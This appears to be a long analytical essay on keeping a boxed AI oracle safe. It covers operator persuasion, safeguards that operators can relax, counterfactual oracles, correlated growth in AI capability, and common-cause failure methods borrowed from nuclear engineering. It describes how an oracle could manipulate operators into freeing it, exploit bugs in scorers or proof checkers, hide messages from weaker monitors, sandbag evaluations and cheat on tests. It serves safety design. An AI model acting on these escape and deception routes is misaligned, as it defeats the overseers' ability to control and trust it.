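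A small average effect can matter a great deal when the act is rare. Suppose operators' willingness to break a rule follows a bell curve, and only one in 2,000 would do it. If an AI shifts everybody by half a standard deviation, the share rises to about one in 380, roughly five times as many. If half were already willing, the same shift would raise the share only to 69%. The bell curve is an assumption, and real operators near the extreme might behave differently. But an oracle needs only one success, and experiments that measure average opinions cannot show how many people are close to breaking a rule.

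### What an operator can undo

On the answer branch of the fault tree, the output limit and the verifier should still be in place if an operator gives in to the AI. In practice, operators often control both, because they set the limit and decide which checks an answer must pass. They also maintain the isolation.

An operator can relax each safeguard in ways that look reasonable. Raising the cap may take one change to a setting. People who checked the Riemann proof had good reasons to install a newer version of one checker and raise another's limit on computing steps, but an operator who badly wants a "yes" could make the same changes for worse reasons. A technician might briefly connect the machine to a network to install an update.

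Suppose the output limit, the verifier and the operator each fail independently 1% of the time. If all three must fail before harm gets through, harm gets through one time in a million. If the operator can switch off the other two, it gets through at least one time in a hundred. The calculation doesn't depend on why the operator fails, so a tired or ambitious operator is as dangerous as a persuaded one.

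Tired operators may be the more common problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. They connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called the "irony of automation". The more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. The 2026 paper is a position paper about AI agents and draws on other people's studies, but the mechanism applies to anyone who reads an oracle's answers all day and almost never finds a bad one.

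As an oracle becomes more capable, its operators can become less alert even if it never tries to persuade them. Operators who see an obvious mistake every morning stay alert, but they probably won't be looking for one that happens once a year.

### Usefulness and competition

As an oracle improves, its restrictions also cost more. Let B be the benefit that operators expect from relaxing a safeguard, r the probability of disaster that they believe this would add, and H the harm a disaster would do. If they simply weigh one against the other, they relax the safeguard when

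B > r × H

A more capable oracle raises B, because a longer or quicker answer from it is worth more, while r tends to fall with every uneventful day. After n good answers, Laplace's statistical rule estimates the chance that the next one will be bad as 1/(n + 2), which is about 1% after a hundred answers and 0.1% after a thousand. The rule is sensible for accidents but useless against an AI that behaves well until it sees an opportunity. The true risk from such an AI may be rising all the time.

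*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step an agent takes, and allows developers to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. It also recommends matching human intervention to how risky and reversible an action is. Relaxing approval requirements makes sense for an honest agent, since people would otherwise waste attention on safe requests, but it also gives a hostile agent a reason to behave well until it is supervised less.

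*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the assumption that a company will supervise its AI at least as well as it supervises its employees. It points out that productivity incentives favour lighter supervision, that reviewers can't keep up with an AI's output, and that people check less as their trust grows.

Competition between developers adds to the pressure, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2012 work on oracles. Every precaution takes time or money, so a developer that takes fewer of them can get more from its oracle sooner. Even a cautious developer may drop a precaution to stay ahead of a more careless rival, reasoning that the world is safer if it wins the race. Its rivals can reason the same way about it, so all the boxes can get weaker even if none of the developers wants that.

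This pressure affects managers as well as the person at the terminal, and it affects every safeguard at once. A company in a hurry may raise the output cap, skip the second proof checker and leave a network connection open in the same week. These failures would share a cause even if the AI had only been useful.

### Narrow questions and more operators

Operators can reduce their exposure by asking questions with short answers, because a bare "yes" contains no argument, however capable the AI. But people are most tempted to drop this restriction when they want to know the reasons for an answer. Stopping the operator from replying also helps, but only partly. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone kept about 70% of the effect.

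Waiting before acting may also help, because persuasion fades, though slowly. Over a third of the effect remained a month after the first of the 2025 experiments.

Another remedy is to require several operators to agree. If each independently had a 0.05 probability of giving in, two would both give in once in 400 occasions, and all of three once in 8,000. But the same argument may work on all of them, and they may persuade one another. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, AI had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 groups of people being persuaded, so choosing operators of different ages or politics would probably not help much. Yudkowsky suggested role-plays with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI could talk to each member in secret, but left them for others to try.

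Developers can also divide the work so that nobody who reads the oracle's answers can change its safeguards. The AI would then have to persuade a reader to persuade someone who can. That second person would hear the argument at human speed, from a colleague who might leave out much of it. This protection weakens if the two groups discuss the answers informally, which may soon happen in a small team.

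Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, giving them regular practice in the skills they would need, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. These measures address inattention. None of the persuasion experiments tested whether training makes people harder to persuade, and the coaching in the 2026 study was for the persuaders.

### Automation that leaves no one to persuade

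If people are the weak point, developers can hand their decisions to simple mechanisms that an AI can't persuade. A timer could release each answer, and a fixed program could apply an output limit that no setting on the machine can raise. This works best if operators can shut the oracle down but can't loosen any restriction, so that an operator who gives in can do little damage.

Automation moves the human decision earlier, to when the rules are written. If the oracle proves frustrating, the same people can build a less restrictive one next year. They would have to do so slowly and in view of their colleagues, which is an improvement over deciding in the middle of a conversation with the AI. But automation doesn't protect against commercial pressure, which still affects decisions made over a year.

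A fixed rule also can't deal with situations its designers didn't foresee. When one arises, people will want an override, and the AI can then try to persuade whoever holds the override.

### The counterfactual oracle

All these remedies leave the AI with a reason to manipulate people. The counterfactual oracle is meant to remove that reason by rewarding the AI only for answers that nobody reads. A random draw selects a few answers to hide, and an automatic scorer grades them. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these occasions erasures. When there is no erasure, the system gives the AI a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer.

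Suppose the question is what a share will cost in three months. Let F be the eventual price and o the oracle's answer, and let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward can be

I × −(F − o)²

so an error of 2 costs four times as much as an error of 1. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the AI does best on average by giving its honest expectation. If an erasure happens, the expected score is

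−Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

where the averages cover only cases in which nobody reads the answer. The AI can't affect the first term, which is the natural uncertainty in the price. It can make the second term zero by answering E[F].

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody read.

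That error remains because the oracle is designed to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions people read would do better to predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because reading it would lead people to act in ways that raised the company's profit by three quarters.

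Unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, a counterfactual oracle can give long answers, or many answers at once, but the scorer must be able to grade them. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, someone has to be ready to test it if the answer is erased, or the AI has no reason to answer well. People also can't ask another oracle the same question when an answer is erased. The first oracle might expect them to, and would then predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

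### What the counterfactual oracle assumes

The scorer has to be beyond the AI's influence. It receives the AI's answer exactly when the AI can earn a reward, so an AI that found a bug in the scorer could exploit it in an answer to get a perfect score. If such a bug exists, a more capable AI is more likely to find and exploit it, as with a proof checker. Developers can reduce this risk by making the scorer accept only a number in a fixed format. They also have to protect the scorer's source for F, because an AI that could alter the reported share price could get the reward without predicting it.

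The random draw must stay secret until the AI has answered. If a side channel reveals that people will read the answer, the AI knows that its reward will be zero whatever it says, so it has no reason to answer truthfully.

The most demanding assumption concerns the AI's motives. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it cares only about its reward in the current episode. Suppose instead that it also cares slightly about getting out. Let a perfect answer be worth 1 to it after an erasure and a useless one 0, let release be worth G, and let erasures happen with probability ε (epsilon). If a manipulative answer is certain to free the AI when people read it, but is useless as a prediction, the AI will manipulate people when

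(1 − ε) × G > ε

If one answer in a hundred disappears (ε = 0.01), this is true for any G above about 0.01. A desire for freedom about a hundredth as strong as the desire for reward is enough, because people read the answer 99 times as often as the scorer does. Raising ε to a half would raise the threshold to 1, but people would lose half their answers.

When the assumptions hold, the design protects against a very persuasive AI because the AI has no use for its persuasiveness. It does not protect against impatient operators, who can replace the design with an ordinary oracle at any time. The operators also have to leave the erased answers unread, which is easy when the question is about share prices but much harder when it is about an epidemic. If the AI expects them to look, it has readers it could manipulate in the cases where it can earn a reward.

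## Whether one general ability drives every kind of failure

A single advance in AI could weaken several safeguards at once if the skills that threaten them improve together. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Persuading operators, satisfying verifiers and finding side channels all draw on the AI's general capability.
2. The general capability of AI is rising.
3. A safeguard becomes more likely to fail as the skill that threatens it improves.

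If all three are true, the safeguards weaken together as AI improves.

People seldom state the third premise, and it isn't true of every safeguard. No skill gets an AI past a correctly reviewed list of answers or a sound proof checker. With other safeguards, much depends on whether the defences improve too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, compares models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attempts to make them break their rules. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. An expert needed ten minutes to make one model break its rules and over seven hours for another, though the two were released only six months apart. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defending their models.

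These attackers were people outside the model, so the result is weak evidence about an AI attacking its own box. It does suggest that defences don't automatically improve as AI becomes more capable. AISI also describes how greater capability could weaken a defence, by letting an attacker and a model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. An oracle could try the same thing on a weak AI reviewer.

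### An adviser on human affairs

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave an early argument for the first premise in *Thinking inside the box*. They claimed that an oracle able to answer questions about human affairs well could solve almost any human problem. To predict how voters will react to a new tax, for instance, it needs to understand economics, politics and psychology. The same knowledge would help it work out which argument might persuade a particular operator, or which false answer a reviewer would believe. Understanding politics doesn't always make a person persuasive, but an AI that can predict its reader's reactions can draft many messages and send only the one it expects to work best.

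In April 2026 AISI described a sandboxed AI agent that worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and some of its recent research, despite AISI's initial precautions. An oracle that was good at this kind of inference would probably also be good at spotting side channels, and it would know more about the person it had to persuade, so the same skill would help it against two safeguards.

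The second premise is much easier to accept. The 2012 paper found no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level, and none has emerged since. Developers can make a boxed oracle more capable by giving it more computing time or replacing it with a newer model.

### One factor behind many test scores

Researchers can look for a general ability by comparing many models on many tests. The usual method, principal component analysis, first rescales the scores so that every test counts equally. It then finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If each pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for

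(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of all the variation. With 12 unrelated tests this is a twelfth, or about 8%, and with 12 perfectly correlated tests it is 100%. Some researchers use factor analysis instead, a related method that concentrates on the variation that tests have in common.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) use scores from the same public leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses scores collected from technical reports and outside evaluations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the institute's own collection of benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyses the WILD dataset, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative work such as storytelling.

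| Study | What it compared | Variation due to the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models in 6 creative fields | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models on 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models on 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Models' results in the WILD dataset | Almost 70% |
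| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, and models with at least 8 scores | About half |

Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical for tests of human intelligence, so AI models' abilities seem to correlate at least as strongly as people's. Epoch AI's figure may be the lowest because its benchmarks are more varied and because it had to estimate many missing scores.

These shares overstate how well one skill predicts another. The average correlation between Zhu's tests was 0.79, which gives a share of roughly 79% in the formula. But at that correlation, a model's rank on one test accounts for only 0.79², or 62%, of the variation in its rank on another. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At 0.68, rank on one benchmark accounts for only 46% of the variation in rank on the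 other. Knowing how well models answer science questions would therefore leave unexplained more than half the variation in, say, how well they use a computer.

None of Zhu's tests measures whether a model can persuade an operator or escape a sandbox. The closest evidence is how well general scores predict performance on something new. Zhu hid each of four tests of paid professional work or tool use in turn and predicted the missing scores from the other eleven tests. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

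### What the second factor captures

Studies differ on how many factors there are besides the general one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which explained only 33% of the variation that the tests shared. Another analysis found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests. Zhu found no second factor distinguishable from chance.

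Epoch AI found a second factor, beyond general ability, that was on the borderline of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". This divide is relevant to a boxed oracle because finding a way out of a sandbox is an agentic task, while writing proofs is mathematics. A Claude model from 2024 or early 2025 was a greater threat to isolation than its mathematical ability suggested.

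Krakauer's second component, by contrast, separates school arithmetic and short programming tasks from harder mathematics and science, and accounts for 7% of the variation in the five-benchmark set. When Krakauer split the models by date and looked at four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Abilities may have started to become less correlated at that point. But the later group contains only four models, so the first component has to account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are.

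In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rate each model with a single number. That number predicts most benchmark scores well, but they accept that one model can be better than another at coding and worse at interpreting images.

### Why the scores rise together

A model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will look correlated if the models come from different years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns about this. Suppose developers improve two skills through separate work, and each skill correlates at 0.8 with the model's release date. The skills will then correlate at 0.64 with each other, even though neither helps with the other.

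Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting for release date, which reduced the general factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from no drop to one of more than 30 points. Zhu reports that a similar adjustment for model size in Kearns' study reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age or size.

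Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for what remains. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise it or leave it alone. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Krakauer makes the related point that a general factor is a statistical summary and need not correspond to a single cause.

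Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last. By November 2026, Claude had helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Either Anthropic worked on its mathematics specifically or the improvement came from general progress, and the proof alone doesn't show which. In either case, anyone who had relied on that weakness as a safeguard would have lost it in little more than a year.

The contingent and deep worlds are equally bad for someone who expects to put one oracle after another into the same box, because each new oracle will probably be better at every kind of attack as long as companies keep paying for progress in all areas. The difference matters to someone who wants an oracle that lacks a particular skill. Developers can choose not to train that skill in the contingent world, but in the deep world the oracle gains it along with its other skills.

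### Hacking, persuasion and proof

AISI's trend reports allow a more direct comparison of the skills that threaten a box. Models have improved very fast at finding software flaws. In late 2023, they completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks that AISI rates at apprentice level, and two years later the best completed about half. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend.

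Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general, using figures from the evaluation group METR. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described another "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

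Persuasion is the clearest exception to the first premise. In the experiments on political opinion, it depended more on later training than on a model's size, and AISI expects the same of future gains. A developer could therefore raise or lower the threat to operators with very little change in general capability.

In 2026, AI abruptly went from assisting with formal proofs to settling famous problems. Its theorem-proving ability seems to be growing more like its hacking ability than its persuasion ability, which makes sense because writing a proof in Lean and finding a bug in Lean's kernel both require careful reasoning about code.

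AISI measures hacking in hours of expert work and persuasion in points of opinion, so its results can't show that hacking is improving faster than persuasion. Progress in hacking would also look steady if AISI plotted the number of doublings instead of the number of hours. The risk to a box depends on how much each improvement adds to the chance that a safeguard fails, and nobody has measured that. Two more points of persuasion might make no difference to a trained operator, while one more doubling in hacking might be enough to escape a sandbox that had held until then.

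### Easy questions that AI gets wrong

Models also fail at some tasks that people find easy, which is further evidence that their abilities are uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less on visual tasks than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

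*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rejects a single scale because some questions are trivial for people but hard for an AI that can prove new theorems, and no single difficulty rating can be right for both. It rates models on four separate skills instead.

This unevenness is less reassuring for a boxed oracle than it might seem. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. Counting mugs also matters little for an oracle that reads and writes text. Weaknesses in persuasion or in finding bugs would be reassuring, but the exam doesn't test either.

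The difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time is more relevant. If an AI can attack a sandbox repeatedly without anybody noticing, it needs to succeed only once, and an attack that works half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding within four tries. Reliability matters much more if failed attempts leave a record that somebody reads, and people shut the AI down after the first one. An AI that must deceive a verifier and persuade an operator in a single attempt, with a 90% chance of doing each, fails about a fifth of the time if the two outcomes are independent.

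### Oracles trained in one field

Developers could try to make the first premise false by building an oracle that knows about only one subject. Epoch AI's example is AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. An oracle trained only on proteins or on mathematics would know nothing about its operators and could hardly talk them into anything. Becoming more skilled in its own field would not make its operators easier to persuade.

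Leaving material out of the training data can work. In October 2026 AISI tested protein models whose developers had removed certain data to prevent misuse, and found the method effective and selective. But the effect did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. Developers who kept an oracle ignorant of people would have to avoid teaching it about them later, despite good commercial reasons to do so, such as wanting it to explain its answers in plain English.

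An oracle's narrowness also protects some safeguards more than others. An oracle that writes proofs in Lean has to be good at Lean, so it may also be good at finding bugs in the proof checker. Its narrowness protects the operators but not the checker. A protein model that knows nothing about people could still propose a molecule that does harm in a way nobody thought to check for.

A narrow oracle is also less useful. If Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom are right, it cannot advise on human affairs, which is what many people would want an oracle for. Even in mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from people working with a general model. Researchers with a narrow oracle might well ask a general AI to interpret its answers, and would then be reading text written by an AI that knows how to persuade.

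### Many models and a single model

Almost all of this evidence compares different models. It can show that models good at one skill tend to be good at another, but not whether a particular model will defeat two safeguards on the same occasion. Suppose a weak AI gets a false answer past the verifier 10% of the time and persuades the operator 10% of the time, while a strong AI does each 50% of the time. The two skills are perfectly correlated across these two models. But the strong AI might defeat both safeguards on half of all occasions, on a quarter, or never, depending on how often the answers that fool the verifier also persuade the operator.

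To find out whether two safeguards fail together, researchers would need a record of how both responded to the same answers from the same AI. Zhu analysed only each model's total score on each test. Studies of whether models give the same wrong answers look at individual questions, but they compare one model's mistakes with another's.

The data are more useful to a developer who doesn't know how capable an oracle is. As the calculation with uncertain capability showed, safeguards can then fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if failures are independent at each level of capability. This happens if an AI that is better than expected at one kind of attack is probably better than expected at the others, and correlations across models are direct evidence about whether that is true. The most relevant correlations are between models of about the same age, because the developer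 already knows when the oracle was built.

A second reason for caution is that the high correlations come from a period when most companies tried to improve everything at once. They might not apply to a model trained for one purpose. Companies already train models specially for cybersecurity, and researchers have done the same for persuasion. Such a model could be far better at one kind of attack than its overall score suggests. A developer who tested only general capability would expect all the safeguards to be slightly weak, when one of them might barely work.

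### When developers underestimate capability

Even if no single ability threatens every safeguard, developers can overestimate the strength of all of them at once. This will happen if they base every estimate on the same figure for the AI's capability and that figure is too low.

As in the earlier worked example, errors in developers' estimates multiply. If three safeguards fail independently, but a common cause leads developers to underestimate each one's chance of failure by a factor of four, they underestimate the chance that all three fail together by a factor of 64.

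Capability figures are likely to be too low. AISI says it may underestimate the most that models can do, partly because it often can't train them further and gives them less computing time than they could use. In its cyber tests, it deliberately caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a limit for them. In more realistic exercises, it has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks even more would probably have helped.

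The software around a model also affects how well it performs. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave to one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that underestimating AI agents' abilities matters more as people give them harder tasks and more freedom. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computing time raised success rates by up to 25% in that study of seven benchmarks, and that newer models gained the most. A fixed cap on computing time therefore understates the newest models' abilities most and makes progress look slower than it is.

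Estimates also go out of date. The length of cyber task that the best models can complete grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer who planned a box in November 2025 from AISI's estimate at the time would have underestimated that length by about a factor of two within a year, and by more for the models that beat the faster trend. Capability can also change between announcements of new models. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, which the version AISI tested earlier could not do.

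An AI might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, and that they can fail at dangerous tasks while doing harmless ones as well as ever. In 2025 it searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, though a few noticed they were in a test and behaved differently. The search relied on an AI monitor that read what the models wrote. In AISI's experiments, such monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder, partly because an honest mistake on a hard task looks much like a deliberate one.

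Developers probably can't catch a sandbagging AI by comparing its results on dangerous tasks with its general scores, because the correlations are too loose. When Zhu predicted scores on a hidden test from the average of the others, the typical error was almost half a standard deviation. If dangerous skills were equally predictable, an AI could score nearly one standard deviation below its true ability and still fall within the range that includes 95% of honest models.

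Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, because a model can cheat. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. An inflated score gives little reassurance that a box will hold, because cheating on a test often means finding a gap that its designers missed.

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't remove the shared error if developers use the same AI as the attacker each time. An oracle that was holding back could fail to persuade the test operators, fool the reviewers or leave the sandbox, and three different teams would each report a good result. A correctly reviewed list of answers avoids this error because its safety doesn't depend on an estimate of the AI's capability.

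## Testing and designing safeguards for independence

Developers could attack the whole box at once and count how often the safeguards fail together, instead of estimating each safeguard's failure rate separately and multiplying the results. But a good box would rarely fail this way, so measuring the rate would take a very long time.

### How long a test would take

Life-critical software may have to run for ten hours with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test such a program. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but engineers would then have only one failure from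 which to estimate the failure rate.

Engineers hoped to get around this by running several versions of a program, measuring each one's failure rate and multiplying the rates. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider the case where the true rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Engineers might take this as evidence of independence, and would then underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

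Tests can therefore disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't establish it for systems that hardly ever fail.

A boxed oracle could have a less demanding target. If people plan to ask 100 questions and will accept a 1% chance of a joint failure, its safeguards can fail together at most once in 10,000 questions on average. About 30,000 realistic attacks without a joint failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. An AI attacker could attack the automated safeguards that many times. But if each test also included a two-hour role-play with an operator, the role-plays would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person.

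Testers can save some of this effort by collecting the attacks that defeat one safeguard and trying only those on the next. Suppose two safeguards each fail against 1% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, about 100 will defeat the first. If the failures were independent, only about one of those would also defeat the second, so if 30 do, the failures are clearly dependent. The second safeguard needs only about 100 tests, which helps a great deal if it is a person. This method can reveal strong dependence, but only for attacks that the testers or their AI can think of.

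### Tests on a weaker AI

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changed during a flight, engineers would have to measure it separately at each stage, which would take even more testing. A box's failure rate can change as the AI becomes more capable, and nobody can test a box against an AI that doesn't exist yet.

Developers could test the box against increasingly capable models and extrapolate the results to more capable ones. Butler and Finelli examined a similar idea for software, in which engineers fix each bug they find and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. For one program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the required standard, and that finding the last one would take 42 years even if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal operation. They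 also saw little reason to think that a statistical model that fits ordinary failure rates would still be accurate at extremely low ones.

A box's behaviour is harder to predict in one respect, because a safeguard can fail without any earlier trend towards failure. For example, a cap on answer length may stop every AI until one finds a dangerous message short enough to fit.

### Looking for causes

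Nuclear engineers can't wait for joint failures either, so they look for the conditions that would produce them. They use the term "coupling factor" for a feature that lets one cause affect several components, such as a design, room or maintenance crew that two pumps share.

*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats a standard example in which humidity disables a pump. A maintenance crew had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly, and a steam pipe later leaked into the room. If the same crew had serviced a second pump there, the leak could have disabled both. Sealing the cabinets, repairing the pipe, separating the pumps and using two crews would each have made a double failure less likely. Engineers can list such causes and defences side by side in a table and look for causes that no defence covers.

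The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) gives special attention to fires, floods and earthquakes, because these can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Its precautions against fire include dividing a plant into fire zones and physically separating backup systems. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives a more systematic method. For each of five levels of defence, it lists the challenges that could stop a safety function from working and the mechanisms that could produce each one.

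Engineers would also like to know how often each kind of cause leads to a joint failure. For a pair of components, they use the alpha factor

α₂ = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of events in which one component fails and n₂ the number in which both fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe calculating this separately for five groups of causes, using records from American nuclear plants. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, the overall figure is 1.07%. It rises to 1.52% for design faults, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environmental causes.

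Wishart and colleagues report a much higher figure, about 22%, for extreme environmental stress. They argue that engineers should not treat these failures as random. If debris blocks a plant's water intake, for instance, engineers should include the blockage in the risk model and work out which equipment it would disable. The same argument supports including an AI's capability explicitly in a model of a box, instead of relying on an average rate of joint failure.

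The estimates by cause are rough. The database allows only one cause per failure, although the pump in the example had several, and it sometimes gives different causes for the same event. Wishart and colleagues find that about a quarter of the estimates are so uncertain that engineers should treat them as undetermined. For now, Ma and colleagues also prefer estimates based on component type.

The number of joint failures recorded at plants also fell, from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. This is good for safety but makes the estimates harder to update. Boxed oracles have no comparable history, so their designers can search for shared causes in the same way but can't use the plants' failure rates.

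### Seven alignment techniques compared

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai applied a similar method to AI alignment, the attempt to build AI that does what people intend. They chose seven influential techniques and seven general failure modes, conditions in which a technique has more than a negligible chance of failing. The failure modes include AIs that collude, AIs that pretend to share people's goals, and developers who won't pay for safety. Dung and Mai then used published research and their own reasoning to judge which techniques each failure mode would undermine.

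One failure mode is AI capability that becomes extreme or rises in sudden jumps.

| Technique | How it works | Does extreme or sudden growth in capability undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate an AI's outputs, and training favours the kinds they rate highly | Yes. People can't judge work far beyond their own abilities |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs using written principles | Yes. The AI giving the ratings may be much weaker than the one in training |
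| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | Yes. A sudden jump could leave the supervisor too far behind |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Yes. At some level, the judge may be unable to follow |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the AI that are linked to traits such as honesty | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a task among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | No. The person's choices control which skills the AIs learn |
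| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Unclear in the summary table, yes in the text |

The reason given for the last "yes" applies directly to an oracle. A capable enough AI might manipulate people into giving it more tools, even if it started without goals of its own.

Techniques that can be added to today's training methods with little expense or loss of performance share almost all their failure modes. The two that avoid most of these failure modes, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have a high "safety tax", meaning that they add a lot of expense or greatly reduce performance. Developers who choose the techniques with the lowest safety tax are therefore likely to end up with several that fail in the same conditions.

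Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and very uncertain. It covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements. Two techniques marked "yes" for capability might also fail at very different capability levels. Dung and Mai did not study boxing, and they set aside monitoring and other protections meant to work even if the AI is badly aligned. They think such protections could be promising additions because they are so different from training.

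### The same method applied to a box

The table below applies this method to the safeguards of a boxed oracle. The analysis is original and does not come from Dung and Mai or any other published study. Each entry shows whether the condition at the top of the column would weaken the safeguard or make it fail.

| Safeguard | Higher capability | A flaw in shared machines | A wrong specification | Pressure on operators |
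|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Length cap: yes. Reviewed list: up to a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof checker | Up to a limit | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human or AI reviewers | Yes | AI: yes. People: partly | Partly | Yes |
| Isolation | Yes | Software: yes. Walls: no | Yes | Yes |
| Operator resistance | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

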